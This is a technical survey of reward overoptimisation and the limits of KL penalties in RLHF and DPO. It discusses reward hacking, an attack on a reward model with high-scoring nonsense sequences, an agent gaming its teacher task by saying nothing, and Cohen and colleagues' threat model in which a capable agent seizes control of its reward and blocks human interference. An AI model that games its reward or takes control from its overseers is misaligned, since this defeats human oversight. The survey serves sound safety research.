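An inaccurate proxy does not have to make the policy worse. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true reward is a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward:

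variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the true reward keeps rising as the proxy does, but only half as much.

Gao and colleagues did see the true reward fall, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. They mainly blame responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, for example, and a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep favouring it long after the extra words stop helping. D's error is also of this damaging kind, because it sits on the response with the highest proxy score. (Noise with heavy tails can cause trouble even when it is independent of quality.)

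### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments with no KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score at any given divergence from the starting policy did not measurably change. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have done.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. The exact solution would lead us to expect this, since the policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. But the true reward was no higher, so in this experiment the penalty only made the policy exploit the proxy more efficiently.

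Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose before training. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the starting point, even without a penalty.

Even if the penalty is only a form of early stopping, it is convenient because a run with a suitable β settles near a good policy. Without a penalty, the run passes through that policy, and designers have to stop it at the right moment. In both cases, they need some measure of true quality to choose β or when to stop.

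### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they train the policy directly on comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against summaries written by people. The win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

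Quality often began to decline before the policy had seen all the data once. With weak penalties, most of the largest models peaked after training on a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse. The smallest model reached much higher divergences than the others at the same β and began to overoptimise almost immediately.

The experiments also covered SLiC and IPO, which use the same margin m between the chosen and rejected responses as DPO but different losses. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops pushing the responses apart once the margin reaches 1. IPO uses (m − 1)², which also pulls the margin back if it goes past 1. SLiC behaved much like DPO. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference policy, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

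Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and this was the form they had used for best-of-n. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

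The likely cause is the gap in DPO's loss described earlier, which leaves responses outside the data unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a small artificial task where they could list every possible sequence. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In the summarisation runs, neither training loss nor accuracy at ranking held-out pairs predicted a model's win rate well, so designers could not have used either to find the peak.

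### A limit on the gain from K nats

The peaks in these experiments come from fitted curves. A separate question is how large the true gain could be if designers made the best possible use of a budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer it with a simple model that also accounts for the amount of preference data:

- There is a large collection of possible responses. Each has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
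- A prompt makes some responses admissible as answers. Each response is admissible with probability p, independently of the others.
- The designers have M comparisons between pairs of responses. They chose the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up.
- The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, provided that its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K.

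The limit on the gain follows from an inequality in the derivation of the exact solution. The penalised objective never exceeds β log Z, so for every policy and every positive β,

E[r] ≤ β × KL + β × log Z

This still holds when the averages run over random rewards, prompts and comparisons as well as responses. The base policy chooses blindly, so the reward of its choice is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For such a reward, the average of exp(r/β) is

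Z = exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) )

Substituting this and using the fact that KL is at most K gives

E[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

β is just a number in this proof, and we can choose whichever value makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The bound grows with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles the bound. If σ = 1, a budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 points, and 8 nats allows at most 4. The first nat raises the bound by 1.41 points, and the eighth raises it by only 0.26.

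*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* had already proved the same bound for a wider class of rewards, those whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's. No algorithm can beat the bound for these rewards. Exceeding it requires a reference policy that produces exceptionally good responses more often.

The proxy reward in the four-response example falls outside this class because D's score is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and D appears once in a hundred samples, far more often than a normal distribution would produce such a score. The reward's standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.56, so the formula would give a maximum gain of 0.39 at 0.24 nats, but the tilted distribution gains 0.43.

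Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression that needs no assumption about the distribution. The tilted distribution's gain is

β × [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ]

In the example, the gain at β = 1 is 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.43. Designers can also estimate this gain by reweighting samples from the reference policy, so they can work out the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence before training.

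Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model and for safety with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence they tested, though it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below the limit even after an extensive search for good settings. These results show that current training wastes part of its KL budget, but they measure the reward used for optimisation, not true quality.

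### The limit set by the data

The bound σ√(2K) doesn't depend on how well the designers know the true reward. But with few comparisons, they can't identify the best responses, however large the KL budget is. Aouad and colleagues derive a second limit from this, again with a short proof.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. They carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. A useful choice must be both admissible for the prompt and included in the comparisons, and on average at most 2pM responses are both. Even given their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or a response outside the comparisons if none was above μ.

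Let G be the gain from that ideal choice. For any positive t, exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (r − μ)) over the useful responses. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tG) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as the previous inequality, with 1/t in place of β and log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Choosing the best t and combining the two limits gives

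gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the budget K and log(1 + 2pM) limits the gain. Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000 comparisons. Then log(1 + 2pM) is 5.3 nats, and the gain can't exceed 3.26 points. Raising the budget from 2 to 8 nats lifts the bound from 2 to 3.26 points instead of to 4, because budget beyond 5.3 nats doesn't raise it. For the bound to reach 4, the designers would need about 149,000 comparisons, roughly 15 times as many.

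Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the ranked responses that are admissible and picks the one with the highest rank. When both the budget and the data are large, its gain approaches

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } )

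The square root of M inside the logarithm roughly halves the second term, so the upper bound is at most about √2 times the achievable gain. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, although averaging out the noise may take many more comparisons.

They advise letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The advice doesn't give a specific budget for a particular project, because p is a stylised measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

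The theory also explains only part of the overoptimisation curve. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this ideal proxy, the average proxy reward always equals the average true reward, so too large a KL budget does not lower the true reward. The theory therefore predicts that the true reward levels off as the budget grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it fell, which requires a reward model that uses the data less well than the ideal proxy does.

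### Testing the law up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model, much larger than the one from 2022. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 real user prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

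They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-n with every proxy. For each M they recorded the highest average gold score over all the values of n they tried, and fitted the results with a + b × f(M) for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for the smallest proxy:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
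| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

For the two larger proxies, the predicted form √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It fit about as well when the researchers reweighted the responses by the tilted distribution instead of using best-of-n. When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, R² fell only to 0.95–0.96.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The case for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies.

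These fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the advice about budgets only indirectly. The researchers used the gold scores to choose the best n, which designers can't do in practice, and they did not train any policies. The law still held even though the gold scores weren't exactly normal. In four prompts the researchers examined, low scores extended further below the average than high scores did above it.

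### What a synthetic judge can show

Almost all of this evidence comes from using models instead of people to score responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. A gold model can score millions of responses and always gives the same response the same score.

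Synthetic experiments are good evidence about what happens when a model learns to imitate a judge from limited data and a policy is then trained to score well with that model. The problem arises with any judge, and the same rise and fall in quality appears with different gold models, different training methods and, in Stiennon and colleagues' work, human judges. The peak is much less likely to occur at the same number of nats when the judges are people.

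Human labels are inconsistent, and this can affect whether a model overoptimises. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully and stayed in close contact with them, but the labelers still agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In experiments with *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, models trained on human preferences overoptimised, while models trained on GPT-4's plain judgments did not. Overoptimisation returned when the simulated annotators varied in their judgments as people do. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency isn't necessary for it, but an experiment without inconsistent labels may make a large KL budget look safer than it is.

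A gold model's mistakes also count as true quality. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes damaging cars, which scored 0.55, so the experiment would record an improvement over the correct answer even though a person would see a mistake.

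Gao and colleagues point out that even a model that perfectly imitated people's choices would miss cases where those choices differ from what people want, such as when a response only appears to do what they asked. The experiment can't measure this difference because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes, since both are language models trained on similar text, and those mistakes would not show up as overoptimisation.

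Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, work with human ratings directly. They use collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people have rated, treat one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others' as the truth, and tilt the collection towards items with high proxy scores. For a small divergence K, they prove that the gain in true quality is approximately

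A × √K + B × K

A depends on how closely the proxy and true quality move together, and B measures how the curve bends. When B is negative, the curve has the same shape that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. Designers can estimate both numbers from a few hundred rated items before any training. Forecasts with both terms were more accurate on held-out items than forecasts with A alone.

However, the forecasts cover only the first 0.10 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in their style experiments. When Choi and colleagues trained a model with DPO, using a reward model as the judge, the gain was about half what the ideal tilt would give at the same divergence.

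The four-response example, where A is 0.53 and B is −0.51, shows why they don't extrapolate. At β = 2, where the policy has moved 0.05 nats, the formula predicts a true gain of 0.09, close to the actual 0.08. But it puts the peak at 0.27 nats, more than twice the true distance of 0.11, because a calculation based on small movements underestimates how quickly D comes to dominate.

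## When a small KL divergence gives no protection

A small KL budget does not always protect against overoptimisation, although in the experiments quality rose at first and fell only once the policy had moved further from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small budget can fail if the reward function occasionally makes enormous errors. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can also fail because the reference policy is only an imitation of the people designers trust.

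### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. What matters in their argument is the upper tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. The tail is heavy if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(at) × P(X > t) → ∞ for every a > 0

Otherwise the tail is light. Normal distributions have light tails, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy ones.

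Suppose that under the reference policy an error exceeds t with probability t⁻², so one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A new policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t, but keeps the relative probabilities of responses above t, and of those below it, the same. Each response above t adds at least t points, so the average reward rises by at least 10. The table gives the KL divergence of this change, and of the same change with an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ.

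| t | New probability of an error above t | KL with tail t⁻² (nats) | KL with tail e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Most of the divergence comes from one term, 10/t times the logarithm of how much likelier the large errors have become. With the tail t⁻² that logarithm is log(10t), which grows much more slowly than t, so the product shrinks towards zero. With the exponential tail the logarithm is roughly t itself, and the product stays near 10. (Tilting the whole distribution is a cheaper way to gain 10 points under the exponential tail, but it still takes 7.6 nats.)

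The policy could gain 10,000 points in the same way by using a larger t. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy exceeds any chosen average reward while staying within any KL divergence, however small. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. One can multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, then compute the token probabilities that produce this distribution.

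A larger penalty coefficient β does not help either. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the penalised objective has no maximum.

In the last row of the table, the policy differs noticeably from the reference policy in about one response in 100,000. If the true reward has light tails, such a small change barely affects its average, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays about where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, since the policy is nearly identical to the reference policy and no worse than it, but the designers don't get the improvement they were training for.

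The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Under the reference policy, an error above one million appears once in 10¹² responses, so training would almost certainly never sample one by chance. It would have to reach errors that large through smaller ones of the same kind. Kwa and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the reward and the divergence may well grow together.

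Kwa and colleagues did produce the failure in one run, using a reward with an obvious path to larger errors. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, using PPO and an adjustable penalty that aimed for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the completions repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. An adjustable penalty can therefore fail to prevent this, but the error was artificial, and the researchers note that limiting the size of rewards would have stopped it.

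### Light tails and independence

The penalty does work if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. One example is the earlier case of normally distributed quality and noise, in which the true reward rises by a fixed share of the proxy's gain.

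An optimum exists at a given β only if the tail is light enough. A normal tail is light enough at every β. With the exponential tail in the table, the average of exp(X/β) is finite only when β is above 1, so weakening the penalty by lowering β to 1 or below brings back the heavy-tailed problem.

The tails of the error distribution also matter for methods that don't use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues considered keeping only responses that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. With slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed errors again leave the true reward where it started, and light-tailed independent errors let it grow without limit. In a simulation of best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, the true reward rose steadily when errors were normal. With most of the heavy-tailed distributions they tried, it peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined.

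Independence is the less realistic condition, as the earlier example of a reward model that favours long answers shows. The weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of quality is not sufficient. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that only responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, receive errors, which are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. A response that scores 8 is then almost certainly a middling one with a large error, because true quality almost never reaches 8. As the score threshold rises, the average true quality of the responses above it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

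Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases in which the error depends on the true reward. In the first, both are normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For each point of proxy reward, the true reward changes by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is always positive if true quality varies more than the error does, which is the case they study. But the formula gives −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so the true reward falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy gains, even though neither tail is heavy.

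In their second case, the true reward is never below 0 and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly on responses with low true reward. If the error has the tail t⁻² and m is large, responses with a proxy score above m have an average true reward of about 1/m². Keeping only responses that score above 100 therefore lowers the average true reward from 1 to about 0.0001. This is worse than the failure Kwa and colleagues describe, because the true reward falls towards its minimum instead of staying at the reference policy's level. The example is constructed, and nobody has shown that a real reward model behaves this way.

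Dependence is also how Kwa and colleagues explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. So were the scores that a smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The search described earlier for high-scoring token sequences found only small gains on extremely improbable text.

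These results are reassuring about ordinary text, but we can learn little from 16,000 samples about errors that occur once in a million. The experiment also measured rewards, not errors, and the two could have different tails, although Kwa and colleagues think that unlikely. A reward model with a finite number of possible inputs always has a highest score, so its tail cannot be heavy in the mathematical sense. It can still cause trouble if its scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values.

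More recent evidence comes from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, which describes an attack on Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The attack trained a small Qwen model to find token sequences that the reward model scores highly. Earlier work had found that such sequences can be nonsense. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Scores from a second reward model rose and then fell, while those from Skywork-Reward-V2 kept rising.

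This shows that training can find extreme scores that ordinary sampling misses. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the theorem concerns the tail of the reward distribution under the reference policy, and the experiment measured rewards during the attack. The setup was also unusual because the reward model was never given the prompt.

Bounding the reward is the most direct remedy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to the square root of KL/2. The 0.00015 nats in the table could then raise the average by at most 0.009. Rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure have this protection automatically. However, the bound has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding only the average makes matters worse, because once the average is near its limit, the policy gains more by returning to the reference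 policy than by improving.

Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. For this reason, some researchers change the reward model instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating the quality of responses. It reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while PPO with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. This suggests that much of the penalty's value comes from compensating for overestimates.

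Existing theory does not yet cover the heavy-tailed case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalised learning with an imperfect reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Closeness to an imitator

Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns the reference policy. Designers usually trust a language model only because it learned to predict text by people, and those people would not do certain things. Pretraining makes KL(people ‖ reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ reference) small. The designers would like to conclude that KL(policy ‖ people) is small too.

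That conclusion does not follow, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Suppose people never take a certain action, but their imitator takes it 1% of the time because it cannot rule the action out. The divergence of the people from the imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, since the policy sometimes does something they never do.

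An odd action with a 1% chance may not matter much by itself, but reward training can find it and make it common. Cohen and colleagues show how little divergence this can take when the reference policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator. They use Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. It gives each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simple programs start with much more weight than complicated ones. It then updates the weights by Bayes's rule.

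Their theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once it happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward, and its KL divergence from the imitator has a limit that depends only on how short a description of the event, the reward function and the target reward can be. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts how people act. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards searches for actions with high reward.
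2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe E, the reward function and the reward to aim for, and they include a fixed amount of code for the search.
3. Before E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data on human behaviour can favour one over the other. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Adding up over all programs, the imitator gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ × log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit.

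More training data helps only by making some events familiar. The events that remain new need slightly longer descriptions, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A policy can also imitate people, which adds nothing to the KL divergence, until a suitable event occurs.

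The limit depends heavily on Δ. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the limit is 14 nats. If it takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of program text, the limit is 693 nats, far above the budgets that Ziegler and colleagues used for a single response. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a chatbot that writes one short answer within 10 nats. It is more worrying for an agent that acts for months, because the limit does not grow with the number of actions. Designers who allow 10 nats per response have allowed 700 nats after 70 responses, which exceeds the 693-nat limit.

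The theorem also doesn't show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that claim with a separate argument that a sufficiently capable agent could secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of how its reward is assigned and preventing people from interfering. Someone who doubts that argument can accept the theorem and still think the policy is harmless. The argument is much less plausible for a model rewarded for its score on a mathematics test than for an agent with broad access to the world.

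### What the Mixtral experiment tests

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, using the experiment described earlier in which an agent plays a teacher and Mixtral-8x7B plays the student. A fixed penalty per token stopped constraining the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent that also kept the agent from learning.

Cohen and colleagues therefore built the KL budget into the network. At each token, the network outputs a proposed distribution and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The software mixes the proposal with Mixtral's own distribution until the divergence equals that fraction of the remaining budget. The budget rose gradually to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. They trained four agents with the 10-nat budget, discarding one that had learned too little, and three with the 20-nat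 budget.

The agents learned to say nothing, as described earlier. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more student replies into each conversation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it judged the original Mixtral's better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat agent's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3% of comparisons.

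Poor conversations alone would show only ordinary overoptimisation. The size of the KL budget makes them evidence about imitation too. A policy within 10 nats of a distribution can consist entirely of behaviour that makes up one in 22,000 samples from it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human conversation than from Mixtral. Their judgment is plausible, but they didn't measure how often teachers behave this way in the training data.

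The result supports the part of the argument about simple patterns, because the agent exploited Mixtral's tendency to continue a silence. The experiment does not test whether a reward-seeking plan would be equally easy to reach. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it is far simpler than a plan to take control of a reward would be.

### From ideal predictors to real networks

An ideal Bayesian imitator gives some probability to many actions in a new situation because it has no data on what people would do there. The theorem depends on this uncertainty, which real networks don't always have.

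*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* examined neural networks trained to imitate experts controlling simulated robots. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the network's uncertainty was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that handles uncertainty more carefully, became less certain away from the demonstrations, as a Bayesian imitator should.

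When the reference policy is overconfident, unusual actions greatly increase the KL divergence, so the switch in the theorem may not be possible with a small KL divergence. But in new situations, the penalty also strongly pushes the policy towards whatever action the reference predicts, even if no person would choose it.

Language models may be closer to the Bayesian ideal than these robot controllers. They predict a probability for every token, and in the Mixtral experiment the model quickly adapted its predictions to a pattern in the conversation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the training were too weak to test the whole theorem. They worry that more careful and open-minded predictors would come closer to satisfying the theorem's assumptions, so improving the reference policy as a predictor might weaken the protection.

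A reply to Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong suggests applying the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. Silence for a whole lesson would look odd in a summary even if each silent turn looked normal. However, summarising text cannot increase the KL divergence between the two models that write it, so if both penalties use the same reference policy, the divergence between summaries is at most the total already measured on the tokens. The suggestion could help only if the summary penalty used a separate and better model of what summaries of human conversations look like.

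### An imitator that asks for help

To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose three models answer "Yes" with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and otherwise answer "No". The imitator gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, which is 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", and asks for help the remaining 60% of the time. If all three models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

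As long as the set includes the correct model of the trusted person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than that person would. Dividing by a smaller number makes the log ratio larger, so

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ trusted person)

Limiting the KL divergence from the imitator then also limits how far the policy can move from the person's behavior. Anything the person would never do has probability zero under the imitator, so a policy with finite KL divergence from the imitator can't do it either. An earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time.

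Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might overlook the same possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and it restricts the policy to things a person might do, which could rule out some of the best solutions.

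### Limiting every ratio

KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it can stay small even when a policy makes a few responses more likely by a huge factor, as long as the policy still gives them rarely enough. An alternative is to limit the ratio π/π_ref for every response. A quantilizer does this by choosing at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses, ranked by reward. It multiplies the probability of each response in that fraction by 1/q and drops the others, so no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

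Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design for agents with an incomplete measure of success. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. It can make a response at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the probability of a one-in-a-million response can rise to at most one in 10,000. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could give the same response 38% of the time. The ratio limit also bounds the average of the heavy-tailed errors in the table. The average error under the reference policy is 2, and the worst 1% of errors average 20, so no policy with a ratio limit of 100 can have an average error above 20.

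The same calculation applies to any harm that the reward leaves out. If the harm is never negative, its average under a quantilizer is at most 1/q times its average under the reference policy. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a theorem that no other method earns more reward with the same worst-case guarantee if designers know nothing about the harm except a limit on its average under the reference policy. *When to use quantilization* explains the intuition behind this assumption, which is that people may forget to mention some failures in a reward function, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

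In the four-response example, where D's high score is a mistake, the highest-scoring half of the reference policy's responses consists of D, B and C. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. Its average true reward is 1.96, compared with 1.58 for the best tilted distribution. With q = 0.01, it always returns D and the true reward is 0. The method does well when good responses are common and bad responses with high scores are rare, as long as q is large enough to keep the bad ones rare in the quantilizer's output.

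Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can select a response only if that response is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability. So best-of-100 can also make a response at most 100 times as likely.

Rényi divergence offers a range of penalties between the two approaches. It has an order α:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log( E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^α ] ) / (α − 1)

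The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* proves that for α above 1, bounding this divergence also bounds the gain in reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though not for tails as heavy as t⁻².

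In the accompanying experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on rewards from a smaller model, and its outputs were scored by a larger reward model. To create heavy tails, the size of each reward was raised to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and its sign was kept. The larger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 showed the same difference between the KL penalty and Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

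The comparison favours the Rényi penalties, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tails. All the runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so a Rényi penalty with the same β restrains the policy more. Raising rewards to a power also changes their scale. A reward of 3 becomes 6,561 when raised to the power of 8, which makes a KL penalty with β = 1 almost irrelevant for that response. Tuning β separately for each penalty would make the comparison more convincing.

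Limiting every ratio does not solve the problem with imitators. In the proof by Cohen and colleagues, the reward-seeking policy makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so a ratio limit excludes that policy only if it is below 2^Δ. Per-decision limits also multiply over a sequence. An agent that may make each of 20 trades ten times as likely can make the whole sequence 10²⁰ times as likely. If the harm comes from the combined trades, as in a market crash, the limit has to cover all 20 together.

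## Lost diversity, and training without the penalty

Designers who train on verifiable rewards have no reward model for the policy to exploit, and many have also dropped the KL penalty. The main reason, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation. But designers also used the penalty to keep the policy varied and to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't test, and a program that checks answers does neither.

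### Reasons to drop the penalty and reasons to keep it

Some designers consider the penalty too conservative for models that reason at length before answering. If such a policy differs from the reference policy by 0.005 nats per token, the difference adds up to 50 nats over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 5 points, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1.

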